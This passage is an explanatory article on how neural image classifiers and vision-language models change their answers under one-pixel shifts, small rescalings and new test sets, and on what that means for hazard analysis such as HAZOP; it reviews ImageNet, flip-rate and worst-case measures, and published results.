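# Sensitivity of Neural Image Classifiers to Small Shifts and New Test Sets, and What It Means for Defining Hazards

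## Image classifiers, test sets and ways to measure sensitivity

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "golf ball" or "suspension bridge". Almost all accurate classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers set those numbers by running the network on labelled pictures and adjusting the numbers slightly whenever the answers are wrong. The resulting programs match or beat people on some well-known tests, but they have two weaknesses. Moving a picture by one pixel, or enlarging it very slightly, can change the label, although a person would not notice the difference. Accuracy also falls when researchers collect new test pictures of the same kinds of object, even if they follow the original procedure.

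Small shifts and new test sets both matter to safety engineers. Much of their work is listing, before a machine goes into service, the ways conditions could differ from what its designers intended. A list for a camera might include glare, fog and a knocked mounting. It is not obvious whether a one-pixel shift belongs on that list, and the question is even harder for a new test set, because every photograph in it may look ordinary.

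### ImageNet and its thousand classes

Most research on the subject uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs that dates from 2009 and is sorted by the concepts of WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 pictures under 21,841 concepts. From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset of 1,000 classes. Researchers usually mean the 2012 version of that subset, ImageNet-1k, when they say "ImageNet". This version holds 1,281,167 training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures (50 per class) and 100,000 test pictures whose labels the organisers withheld. Published accuracies therefore mostly come from the validation pictures, which in practice serve as the test set. The classes cover animals, plants, foods, tools and scenery such as lakesides and valleys,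 according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). Some are very specific, including 120 breeds of dog.

How pictures were selected for the collection affects every later attempt to replicate it. The organisers searched for each class on several image search engines, using its name, synonyms and translations into languages such as Chinese and Spanish. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then read a definition of the class and judged whether each picture showed it. A picture was included once enough workers agreed that it did. The number of votes required varied by class, and was higher for a Burmese cat than for a cat.

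Each photograph has a single label, even where a strawberry lies next to an apple, because the workers were not asked what else was in the picture. The contest therefore accepted five guesses per photograph. Top-5 error is the share of photographs whose label is not among the five guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained person.

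Top-1 accuracy is stricter and has become the usual figure. It counts only the class to which the classifier gives its highest score:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) = y_i\}$$

Here x_i is one of N pictures, y_i is its label and f(x_i) is the classifier's prediction. The symbol **1** equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, measured accuracy on the original labels of 91.33% for EVA-02, a large vision network, and 72.54% for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that also accepts pictures. They used 48,114 of the 50,000 validation pictures, because the rest contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Their seven trained annotators also relabelled the whole validation set, judging about 12% of the original labels wrong and finding objects of several classes in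 a third of the pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues had found only 5 errors in 1,500 test pictures. Much of the difference is probably due to the later team's greater effort. They compared look-alike classes side by side and rewrote class definitions that did not fit. They also relabelled a "Saharan horned viper" as a sidewinder after a reverse image search led them to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

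### From photograph to label

Networks normally accept pictures of one fixed size, but photographs vary in size. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, follow the standard preparation, resizing each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and cropping a 224 by 224 window, normally from the centre. The window is 32 pixels smaller than the resized photograph in each dimension, so it could sit in 33 × 33 = 1,089 positions. The accuracy figure uses the network's answer at the central position, though nothing in the scene makes that position special.

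During training, each time a photograph comes up, the software picks a square of random size and position inside it and rescales the square to 224 by 224 pixels. Over many rounds, the network processes the same object at different positions and sizes. Engineers call this data augmentation. The hope, as Azulay and Weiss (2018) explain in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, is that the network will learn to ignore position and size.

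A convolutional network, one of the two dominant designs, slides small filters (grids of weights a few pixels wide) across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply more filters to these maps to detect larger and more complicated patterns. The network also subsamples, keeping only some positions in a map, such as every second or fourth, to save computation. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) analyses VGG, an older network that halves its maps five times, reducing a side of 224 pixels to 7 positions. A last stage, which in many networks averages each map over all positions, computes one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

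A vision transformer begins by cutting the picture into square patches that do not overlap. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224-pixel picture yields 14 × 14 = 196 of them. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, describe the steps that follow. A linear map turns each patch into a list of numbers, a token, and the network adds a code for the patch's place in the grid. One extra token, the class token, belongs to no patch. In every layer an operation called attention computes

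$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d}\right)V$$

where Q, K and V are three linear transformations of the table of tokens and d is the width of Q and K. In words, each token receives a weighted average of all tokens, with weights that depend on how well their contents match. At the end the network computes the class scores from the class token.

### Invariance, and two ways to move a picture

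Azulay and Weiss trace the belief that small shifts should not affect convolutional networks to Fukushima, who designed the neocognitron, a forerunner of these networks. He argued in the 1980s that shifting a pattern would not change the response of the neocognitron's final layer.

Two definitions make the idea exact. Let T_Δ be the operation that moves a picture by Δ, a number of pixels down and across. A function f is shift-invariant if its output does not change when the input moves, and shift-equivariant if the output moves along with the input:

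$$\text{invariant: } f(T_\Delta x) = f(x) \qquad\qquad \text{equivariant: } f(T_\Delta x) = T_\Delta f(x)$$

Shift invariance and shift equivariance must each hold for every picture x and every shift Δ. A label should be invariant, since a golf ball is still a golf ball wherever it is in the frame. A feature map should be equivariant, since it records where patterns occur and those locations move with the picture. Zhang also defines a weaker, periodic form of each property, in which the equality holds only for shifts that are multiples of some number N. With N = 2, the equality holds when the picture moves by two pixels but may fail when it moves by one.

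Azulay and Weiss also distinguish full from partial invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, even if the pattern is unlike anything in its training set. A partially invariant system does so only for patterns it trained on or ones that closely resemble them. Data augmentation alone can be expected to yield only partial invariance, which doesn't help with unusual photographs.

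What "moving a picture" means also needs settling, because a picture has edges. In a cyclic shift the pixels that leave on one side reappear on the other. For a picture of height H and width W,

$$(T_\Delta x)(h, w) = x\big((h - \Delta_h) \bmod H,\ (w - \Delta_w) \bmod W\big)$$

where h and w are the row and column of a pixel. No information enters or leaves, which makes cyclic shifts convenient for proofs and for clean experiments. Zhang used them on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny 32-by-32 pictures in ten classes, so that any instability had to come from the network. No camera produces them, however.

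A crop shift moves the 224-pixel window across the larger photograph. Moving it one pixel to the right, for example, drops a column of pixels on the left and adds a new one on the right, so 1/224 of the picture, or under half a percent, is new. A network could therefore be perfectly invariant to cyclic shifts and still change its answer because of that one column. Shifman and Weiss point out that turning a camera by a small angle about its optical centre has the same effect as a crop shift. They regard crop shifts as the realistic case, and Zhang used them for the ImageNet experiments.

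Real cameras do not turn in steps of whole pixels, so Michaeli and Soudry treat a picture as samples from a smooth underlying signal, which lets them define half-pixel shifts by interpolation.

Azulay and Weiss made their one-pixel changes in four ways. In the first, they shifted the crop along the diagonal. In the second, they shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it at random on a black 224-pixel canvas and moved it by one pixel, which kept the whole photograph in view. The third was the same, except that they filled the black area with colours blended from the nearby picture. In the fourth, they kept the small picture in place and enlarged it from 100 to 101 pixels to test rescaling. Cropping changes what is visible at the border, while the canvas versions look unlike most training photographs.

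The one-pixel shift is unrelated to the "one-pixel attack" of Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017). In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, they left the picture in place and changed the value of a single pixel. For each picture, they used a search method called differential evolution to find a pixel and a value that would produce a wrong label. They succeeded on 68.36% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures and 16.04% of the ImageNet ones, using networks that are now outdated. A one-pixel shift instead gives nearly every position in the grid its neighbour's value. Azulay and Weiss stress that they applied the same fixed change to all pictures, without searching for one that would fool the network. The failures they found therefore concern everyday reliability and don't require an attacker.

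### The measures

A flip is a change in the predicted label between two versions of the same picture, whether or not either answer is right. The flip rate for a given shift Δ is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(T_\Delta x_i) \neq f(x_i)\}$$

Azulay and Weiss write the probability of a flip, meaning a change in the classifier's top prediction, as "P(top-1 change)". The formula does not use the true label y_i, so researchers can measure flips on unlabelled photographs, and errors in ImageNet's labels do not affect the result.

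Consistency turns this around and averages over a set D of allowed shifts as well as over pictures:

$$C = \frac{1}{N\,|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\Delta \in D} \mathbf{1}\{f(T_\Delta x_i) = f(x_i)\}$$

Consistency is one minus the average flip rate over the same shifts. Zhang uses a slight variant that compares two randomly shifted copies of an image, rather than a shifted copy and the original, so figures from different papers are not always directly comparable. A program that gives every image the same label is 100% consistent, so consistency means little without a measure of accuracy.

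The mean accuracy change is the average accuracy on shifted pictures less the accuracy on the originals. If A(Δ) is the top-1 accuracy after shift Δ, and A(0) the accuracy without one, then

$$\Delta A = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\Delta \in D} A(\Delta) - A(0)$$

Worst-case accuracy is far more demanding. A picture counts only if the classifier gets it right under every allowed shift:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\Delta \in D} \mathbf{1}\{f(T_\Delta x_i) = y_i\}$$

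Suppose D contains nine shifts and the classifier is right under eight of them. The picture then counts as 8/9 toward average accuracy and 0 toward worst-case accuracy. Enlarging D can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so the figure is meaningless without the range of shifts. Michaeli and Soudry call this quantity "adversarial accuracy". Shifman and Weiss report a related measure, "adversarial robustness", which requires only that the label stay the same under every shift, even if it is wrong, and could more plainly be called worst-case consistency. The averages are the fair measure for a photo library that labels each picture once, but the worst case is more suitable for a camera that shakes on a moving machine when a decision depends on each frame.

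A sceptic might object that flips happen only when two classes are nearly tied, so that a trifle tips the balance. To meet this, Azulay and Weiss also recorded the mean absolute change in probability. They took the class that came out on top for the first picture and averaged the amount by which its probability rose or fell in the second. A classifier that merely dithers between 0.41 and 0.40 would show many flips and almost no change on this scale. (The quantity concerns probabilities and has nothing to do with the mean accuracy change, despite the similar name.)

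Shifman and Weiss test a network's representation, its last internal list of numbers, rather than its predicted label. Other programs often use this representation without using the 1,000 classes. Shifman and Weiss use it to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and check whether a shift changes which picture is chosen. This is a harder test than keeping the label, since all the candidates belong to the same class.

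### Why accuracy hides most flips

Most people would compare accuracy before and after a shift, but that comparison leaves out a good deal. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts each pair of answers, one for the original picture and one for the altered copy, into five outcomes. An invented example with 1,000 pictures shows how the outcomes add up.

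| Outcome | Symbol | Original | Shifted copy | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip | h | right | wrong | 50 |
| Correction | r | wrong | right | 45 |
| Changed error | w | wrong | wrong, with another label | 25 |
| Persistent error | s | wrong | wrong, with the same label | 130 |
| Retained correctness | k | right | right | 750 |

With the symbols standing for shares of all pictures, the accuracy on the originals is h + k, and on the shifted copies r + k. The k cancels in the subtraction:

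$$\text{accuracy decrease} = (h + k) - (r + k) = h - r \qquad\qquad F = h + r + w$$

In the example, accuracy falls from 80% to 79.5%, a drop that many people would attribute to noise. But the flip rate is (50 + 45 + 25)/1,000 = 12%. Accuracy barely changes because the 45 corrections offset 45 of the 50 harmful flips.

The two accuracies alone leave a wide range of possible flip rates. Given 80% and 79.5% on 1,000 pictures, the number of corrections could be anything from 0 to 200, since 200 pictures were wrong to begin with, and there are always five more harmful flips than corrections. The flip rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.5% to 40.5%. Calculating it requires a record of both answers for each picture.

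The 45 corrections improve the test score. But they are nearly as troubling as the harmful flips for someone who has to rely on the program, because they show that the right answer also depended on the position of the window.

ImageNet's labels make flips somewhat harder to interpret, because an image can have more than one correct answer. One validation photograph that Volkov and colleagues relabelled shows a computer mouse, which is its official label, but also a desk, a keyboard and a T-shirt. If a shift changes the answer from "computer mouse" to "desk", the standard scoring counts a harmful flip, although both answers are true. Some flips on ImageNet are of this kind, so not every flip is a mistake, even though nothing in the scene explains the change.

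Even the five counts leave out confidence. Many systems act on an answer only if its probability reaches a threshold, and Wei and colleagues give a small example with the threshold at 0.8. Two pictures start out correctly classified, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so the system acts only on the first. After the alteration, one picture is still classified correctly, at 0.6, and the other is misclassified, at 0.8. If the picture that began at 0.9 is still correct, the system no longer acts on that correct answer. If it is misclassified, the system acts on a wrong answer where it previously acted on a correct one. Both cases give the same counts, one retained correct answer and one harmful flip.

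### Guide words, and the engineer's question

A common way to search for such dangers in advance is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The process industries developed it in the 1970s, and it now has an international standard, IEC 61882. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, describes the basic procedure. A team divides the plant into parts and names the parameters of each part, such as temperature, pressure or flow. It then pairs every parameter with every word on a short list of guide words ("no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse", "other than", and some that concern timing), and each pair that makes sense is a deviation.

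Suppose a valve should pass ten litres of cooling water a minute. Combining "no" with "flow" gives no flow, perhaps because the valve has stuck shut. "More" gives twenty litres and "less" gives three. "Reverse" means water running back towards the pump. "As well as" could be grit in the water, and "other than" could be oil in the pipe instead of water. For each deviation, the team writes down possible causes, consequences and safeguards. For "no flow", these might be a stuck valve, an overheated bearing and a temperature alarm.

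The method is useful because it makes people consider things they would otherwise have skipped. Guiochet observes that its results depend heavily on which parameters the team chose at the start. The work also grows quickly. For a robot that helps patients stand up, a single task with nine conditions and six guide words yields 54 possible deviations. Guiochet also concedes that no single technique finds every hazard.

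Engineers have drawn up long guide-word lists for computer vision by treating properties such as light as parameters, so that "more light" means glare. The valve's table, however, relies on an unstated assumption that tiny departures have tiny effects. A flow of 10.01 litres does no harm, so the team can set a tolerance and treat any flow within it as normal operation. A classifier that changes its output after a one-pixel shift breaks this assumption. If the camera has a 60-degree field of view and the image is 256 pixels wide, one pixel corresponds to a turn of roughly a quarter of a degree, which is less than the play in many mountings. An engineer can write "camera direction, other than intended" in the table, but any tolerance she sets will either allow shifts that change the output or put the camera permanently out of tolerance.

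With a new test set, an analyst may be unable to set a tolerance. The classifier can make more mistakes than it did on the old pictures even when light, focus and camera angle are ordinary in every photograph, so she has a guide word but no parameter to apply it to.

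## How often a small shift or rescaling changes the answer

Published figures for the effect of a one-pixel shift range from about 2% to more than 60%, mostly because researchers counted different things. The low figure is the share of photographs whose label changes when a strong recent network's cropping window moves one pixel in a random direction. The high figure is the share for which at least one such move changes which of 1,300 other photographs a plain vision transformer ranks as most similar. Neither figure measures lost accuracy. The numbers behind the often-repeated claim that a one-pixel shift "sharply reduces accuracy" nearly always count changed answers or the worst result of a search.

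### Small pictures on a black canvas

The first systematic measurements date from 2018 and 2019, and their highest flip rates come from the least realistic pictures. Azulay and Weiss ran 1,000 random pictures from the ImageNet validation set through six pretrained networks, three from the software package Keras and three from PyTorch. The table gives the flip rates for two of their four one-pixel changes, shifting a crop diagonally and shifting a 100-pixel picture on a black canvas.

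| Network | Package | Flips, crop | Flips, black canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

The often-quoted 30% flip rate is the least stable result in this range. It occurs only with a network that was modern at the time, in its Keras copy, on small pictures surrounded by black. The two copies of ResNet50 have the same architecture, but their flip rates on ordinary crops differ by more than a factor of two, so training or image preparation must also affect the rate. Engineers who want the figure for their own system have to measure it.

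These results give little support to the worry that the changed answers are mostly near-ties. The mean absolute change in probability for the PyTorch networks was about 0.04 on crops and between 0.06 and 0.09 on the canvas, even with all the pictures that kept their label included.

Azulay and Weiss did not report accuracy before and after the shift, but their design makes a large difference almost impossible. They placed each crop or small picture at random and then moved it by one pixel, so the second position is as random as the first, except at the edges of the allowed range. Changes from a right answer to a wrong one should therefore balance changes from wrong to right, on average.

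Azulay and Weiss acknowledge that the networks in the canvas tests were not trained on small pictures surrounded by black. They argue that the results still show a lack of full invariance, which, unlike partial invariance, would hold even for such unusual images. They also varied the size of the embedded picture. When it was about 220 pixels wide, close to the input size VGG16 and ResNet50 expect, shifting or enlarging it by one pixel changed the label about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, the figure rose to about 30% for the more modern networks.

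The 30% figure is good evidence against full invariance, but an engineer can't learn much from it about how a particular camera will behave. A distant pedestrian is small, like the picture on the canvas, but street and sky surround her instead of black pixels. The 10% figure for nearly full-size pictures is more useful and roughly agrees with the crop results.

Azulay and Weiss also describe an earlier experiment by Engstrom and colleagues, from *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* (2017), which likewise resized and moved pictures on a black background and found that networks with standard data augmentation were not invariant. The title refers to fooling a network by searching for a rotation and a shift that make it misclassify a given picture. Azulay and Weiss did not search, so their 6% measures something different from Engstrom and colleagues' worst-case figures, even when both concern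 a shift.

### Cyclic shifts and the worst of 169

Michaeli and Soudry measured the effect of cyclic shifts, which keep the picture at its normal size, on XCiT, a vision transformer with some convolutional layers. They trained two sizes of it on ImageNet as baselines for their own modified version. The smaller, XCiT-Nano, had a top-1 accuracy of 70.4%, and a random cyclic shift by whole pixels changed 16.3% of its predicted labels. XCiT-Small had an accuracy of 82.0%, and the same kind of shift changed 8.6% of its labels. Random half-pixel shifts changed slightly more, 18.0% for XCiT-Nano and 10.2% for XCiT-Small.

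They then measured worst-case accuracy. For each photograph they tried every whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction, a grid of 13 × 13 = 169 positions including the original, and counted the photograph as correct only if the network classified it correctly at all of them. By this measure accuracy did fall sharply, to 50.9% for XCiT-Nano and 70.9% for XCiT-Small. Of the photographs that XCiT-Small classified correctly without a shift, it misclassified about one in seven at one or more of the other positions.

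The half-pixel search gave almost the same result, 52.9% and 71.3%. Both searches used 169 positions, but the half-pixel positions lie at most three pixels from the centre. The network failed nearly as often within half the distance, so the result doesn't show that half-pixel shifts are slightly less disruptive.

Because wrapping a picture around leaves artefacts at the seam, Michaeli and Soudry repeated the worst-case test with crop shifts. They added three published transformers: CvT-13 and Swin-T, which borrow ideas from convolutional networks, and the plain ViT-Base. The worst-case accuracy of ViT-Base fell furthest as the allowed shift grew to six pixels. But for shifts of up to one pixel, including fractions of a pixel, ViT-Base held up better than CvT-13, Swin-T and the unmodified XCiT. Choosing a network by its crop-shift score could therefore be a mistake if the camera's movement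 shifts the image by a pixel or less.

### Moving the crop on ordinary photographs

Shifman and Weiss (2024) ran the closest laboratory imitation of a slightly turned camera. They used 1,000 random ImageNet validation photographs in which the labelled object stays inside every possible 224-pixel crop, so a changed answer could not result from the object leaving the frame. The networks they tested included the older ResNet50 and the tiny and large versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022. They also tested two models that engineers use as a starting point for many other tasks. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion pairs of pictures and captions, and DINOv2 on a very large collection of pictures without labels.

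For random shifts, they measured how often the answer changes on average. For searched shifts, they checked whether the answer changes at any position one pixel away, including diagonally. The table shows their stability scores converted to rates of change.

| Network | Accuracy | Label changes, random shift | Label changes, searched shift | Nearest neighbour changes, random shift | Nearest neighbour changes, searched shift |
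|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 78.3% | 3.9% | 10.2% | 16.9% | 40.8% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

(OpenCLIP's accuracy comes from comparison with similar labelled pictures, and the others' from a trained final layer, so its accuracy is not directly comparable.)

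The last column is the source of a widely repeated claim. Shifman and Weiss write in their summary that a one-pixel translation can significantly change the representation of about 40% of test images in models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. The claim is based on figures of 43.0% and 37.6%, the shares of photographs whose nearest neighbour, not label, changed for at least one of the neighbouring positions. On the same 1,000 photographs, DINOv2 kept its label in 97.6% of random one-pixel shifts.

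A changed nearest neighbour is not necessarily a mistake. Shifman and Weiss tested 1,024 different crops of one picture, of a baby with a lens cap. As the crop moved, DINOv2's nearest neighbour kept switching between four training photographs, all of which resembled the original. This hardly matters for a program that only has to output "lens cap". It matters more if the program stores the neighbour's identity, for instance to recognise a particular object again, because moving the crop by one pixel can then change the stored result.

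Higher accuracy does not always come with more stable neighbours. DINOv2's accuracy was only 49.0% on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, but a one-pixel shift found by search changed its neighbour for 25.1% of photographs there, compared with 37.6% on ImageNet.

Newer networks change their labels less often. In the same test, a random shift changed 5.5% of ResNet50's labels and 2.1% of the large ConvNeXt's. Shifman and Weiss observe that the more accurate networks generally flipped less. This is probably in part because, when a network strongly favours the right class, its scores can change more before another class overtakes it. These results don't show that the problem is going away, though, because a label is a very coarse summary of what a network computes, and the nearest-neighbour results have improved much more slowly.

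A random one-pixel shift can lower DINOv2's average accuracy by at most 2.4 points, because accuracy can't fall by more than the flip rate. The true loss is probably far smaller, because Shifman and Weiss found that DINOv2 was only slightly less accurate on crops from random positions than on central ones, and those crops could be many pixels apart.

#### Which photographs flip, and how far the camera must move

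DINOv2 changed its label on 2.4% of random one-pixel shifts, and 6.6% of photographs changed label under at least one of the eight possible shifts. The changes are therefore concentrated in a small share of the photographs. Within that share, roughly three of the eight shifts changed the label (2.4 divided by 6.6 is a little over a third), while more than 93% of photographs kept their label under all eight. The ratio is similar for ResNet50.

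For a camera on a machine, errors concentrated in a few scenes are a different hazard from a 2.4% error rate spread over all scenes. In most scenes, a one-pixel shift would not change the answer. In a few, the answer would keep changing for as long as the camera was pointed at them. Averaging over successive frames could help in those scenes if most frames are classified correctly, but would make the results worse if most are not.

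Most of the instability under random shifts already appears at one pixel. When Shifman and Weiss allowed random shifts of up to nine pixels instead of one, DINOv2's flip rate rose from 2.4% to 4.1%, and ResNet50's from 5.5% to 8.4%. Writing a mounting tolerance into the analyst's table would therefore help only partly, since tightening the mounting from nine pixels of play to one would remove less than half of the flips. The searched rates grow faster, to 15.8% and 30.2%, as expected when the number of positions to search rises from eight to 360.

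The shifts described so far were all made by editing images. Video provides natural ones, because the camera or the subject moves a little between frames. Azulay and Weiss include a clip of an otter in which a barely visible change of posture made InceptionResNetV2, one of their Keras networks, abruptly lower its score for the right class. The clip shows that such failures occur outside laboratory protocols, but it is a single example chosen to illustrate the point, so it gives no rate. A change of posture also alters more than position, so the cause is harder to isolate than with a crop.

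### Models that answer questions about pictures

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and replies in words. It contains a vision network, usually a vision transformer, that passes its results to a language model. Because vision-language models do not choose from 1,000 labels as many image classifiers do, researchers test them by asking a question with few possible answers, altering the picture and checking whether the answer stays the same.

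Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested five open models and two closed ones, GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of their tests used NaturalBench, whose 7,600 items each pair a question with two photographs that call for different answers, so a model cannot succeed by ignoring the picture. They shifted each picture cyclically to the left and right, in steps of four pixels up to sixteen, and asked the question again each time. They also shrank each picture to 0.9 of its size. For the open models, they turned off the random sampling that normally varies a language model's wording, so any changed answer from those models came from the changed picture.

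| Model | Shifts that changed the answer | Questions that at least one shift changed | Answers that shrinking to 0.9 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 6% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 8% | 24% | 9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 4% | 11% | 2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 6% |

(The "B" figures are billions of adjustable numbers. The two closed models answered questions on the first 560 pictures only.)

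The first column corresponds to a flip rate and the second to a search over eight shifts. The changes are again concentrated in certain questions, and where any shift changed the answer, about a third of the shifts did. A flip is also more serious on a yes-or-no question than on ImageNet, because it always turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, whereas a flip on ImageNet can replace one wrong label with another, or "computer mouse" with "desk" when both may be true of the image.

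In one of Rosenfeld and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-VL answers "yes" when asked whether a picture shows two monarch butterflies, and "no" when the picture moves two pixels to the left. They point out that the model's probability made large jumps from one offset to the next rather than hovering around one half. On SeedBench, a broader set of questions, at least one shift changed the answer to 31% of the questions about counting objects and 14% of those about the general scene. Counting depends more on small details than recognizing a scene does.

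Some models resize every picture to a fixed format before processing it; LLaVA-1.5 uses 336 by 336 pixels. Shrinking a photograph to 0.9 scale therefore changes little once the model has stretched it back, which probably explains LLaVA's 2% rate. Rosenfeld and colleagues also shrank the pictures and filled the margin with black or white, so that the objects were smaller in the frame. LLaVA's rate then rose to 5%, and those of Phi-3.5-Vision and InternVL to 6%.

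Rosenfeld and colleagues' combined figure for GPT-4o, the share of questions whose answer changed under at least one of 27 alterations, is 93%. This is weak evidence about small shifts, because nearly all of it comes from one alteration that isn't small, which prints phrases such as *Answer "No"* in red across the middle of the picture. That alteration alone changed the answer to 92% of the questions at least once, while shifts changed the answer to 19%.

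OpenAI and Google have both replaced these two closed models, and figures for models from 2024 can't be assumed to hold for their successors. Still, scale and commercial development had not removed the weakness by 2024, since the 8% for GPT-4o matches the worst of the small open models.

### Resizing and distortion in newer open models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is the widest test of models from late 2025 and early 2026. It covers eleven open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, using pictures altered in 49 ways. It applies 42 of these alterations at three strengths and the other seven, such as flipping the picture, at only one, which makes 133 settings. None is a plain pixel shift, but they include resizing, rotation and local distortion. The figures below are for nine of the models, which answered directly without writing out their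 reasoning, on 869 multiple-choice questions from the MMBench benchmark. The main measure here is average accuracy, so a drop means the models answered fewer questions correctly.

Enlarging a picture by a factor of 1.5 lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model. A factor of three lowered it by 11.8 to 18.9 points, and a factor of six by 26.3 to 33.9, the largest drop from any alteration. At a factor of six, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters fell from 90.2% to 60.0%, compared with 42.0% when it was given no picture. Saxena and colleagues call this spatial fragility.

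The result is hard to interpret because the paper gives the enlargement factor but not whether the software cropped the enlarged picture. If the software kept the whole picture, the model lost no information and the failure is remarkable. If it cropped the picture back to its original size, only one thirty-sixth of the scene remained at a factor of six, and a person would fail too. Cropping would also be an ordinary explanation for the loss at a factor of 1.5, where it removes more than half of the area. The enlargement figures therefore cannot be compared with those for Azulay and Weiss's one-pixel rescaling, which kept the whole image in view.

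Milder geometric changes lowered accuracy much less. Neither a rotation by 5 degrees nor a reduction to three quarters of the original size is among the five most harmful low-strength alterations for any of the nine models, so neither lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.8 points. Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, though. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that an even smaller reduction in size changed up to 9% of answers in their models, and Saxena and colleagues' accuracy figures don't rule out a similar rate here.

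They do break some of the losses into harmful flips (right to wrong) and corrections (wrong to right). Over all the low-strength alterations on MMBench, the models made harmful flips on 1.8% of questions and corrections on 1.05%. Accuracy therefore fell by about 0.7 points, while at least 2.8% of the questions changed between right and wrong. At high strength, harmful flips rose to 6.3% and corrections to 1.8%. Small changes typically produce flips that cancel out, and a net loss appears as the changes grow.

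"Glass blur" is the closest in the set to a small shift. It imitates frosted glass by moving pixels short distances, in different directions in different parts of the picture. At its lowest strength, it reduced accuracy by an average of 8.1 points over the nine models, and between 7.9% and 14.2% of answers went from right to wrong. Darkening a picture to a tenth of its brightness turned only 2.5% to 6.6% of answers from right to wrong, although a person would notice the darkness at once. The accuracy loss from glass blur did not grow with strength. In the InternVL family, it was 9.8 points at low strength and 7.1 at high.

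More computation did not help much. Two Qwen3-VL models that reason at length before answering lost 29.5 and 30.8 points under the strongest enlargement, while their direct-answer counterparts lost 26.3 and 30.2.

### When the object moves to another part of the picture

Vision-language models are also sensitive to much larger changes in position. Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, took 10,000 captioned pictures from the web and placed each in a three-by-three grid with eight unrelated pictures. They asked the model whether any picture in the grid matched the caption, and repeated this with the matching picture in each of the nine cells. Moving the picture to the next cell shifts it by 280 pixels, so the test measures whether the model's answer depends on where the matching picture is, not whether it changes under imperceptible shifts.

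Accuracy varied with the cell that held the matching picture. It ranged from 65.9% to 77.8% for LLaVA-v1.6 and from 68.0% to 76.2% for Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters. The steadiest model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, still varied between 80.0% and 84.2%. With 10,000 questions per cell, differences of several points are far too large to be chance. Unlike nearly all the pixel-shift results, these are differences in average accuracy, but their meaning is limited because every grid contains the matching picture. The right answer is always "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% in all nine cells. The test shows that how readily a model finds a match depends on position, but it doesn't measure how often the model would report a match that isn't there.

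Zhu and colleagues also tested which part of the model was responsible. They pasted each of 1,000 pictures alone on a white background, in each of the nine positions, and compared the vision network's output with the caption. The similarity stayed almost constant across positions in all five models they tested this way. They conclude that position does not affect how the vision network represents a picture's content, and that the bias arises later, in the language model.

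That conclusion holds for the general meaning of a picture at nine coarse positions, but it doesn't extend to single pixels. A similarity score averaged over many pictures can stay level while the details that separate one photograph from a very similar one change. Shifman and Weiss tested those details and found that DINOv2, a vision network with no language model attached, matched a picture to a different neighbour after a shift of one pixel.

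## Why an imperceptible shift changes the output

A one-pixel shift can change the predicted label because the network keeps only some positions of its feature maps, and the shift changes which details fall on those positions. Training makes many predictions insensitive to such shifts, but mainly for photographs that resemble the training set.

### Convolution without subsampling

A network that never subsampled would not have the problem. Let r(x) be the response of a filter at position x. If the picture moves by δ, the filter finds the same patterns δ further along, so the new response at x is r(x − δ). Summing or averaging over all positions removes the difference, because both sides add up the same numbers:

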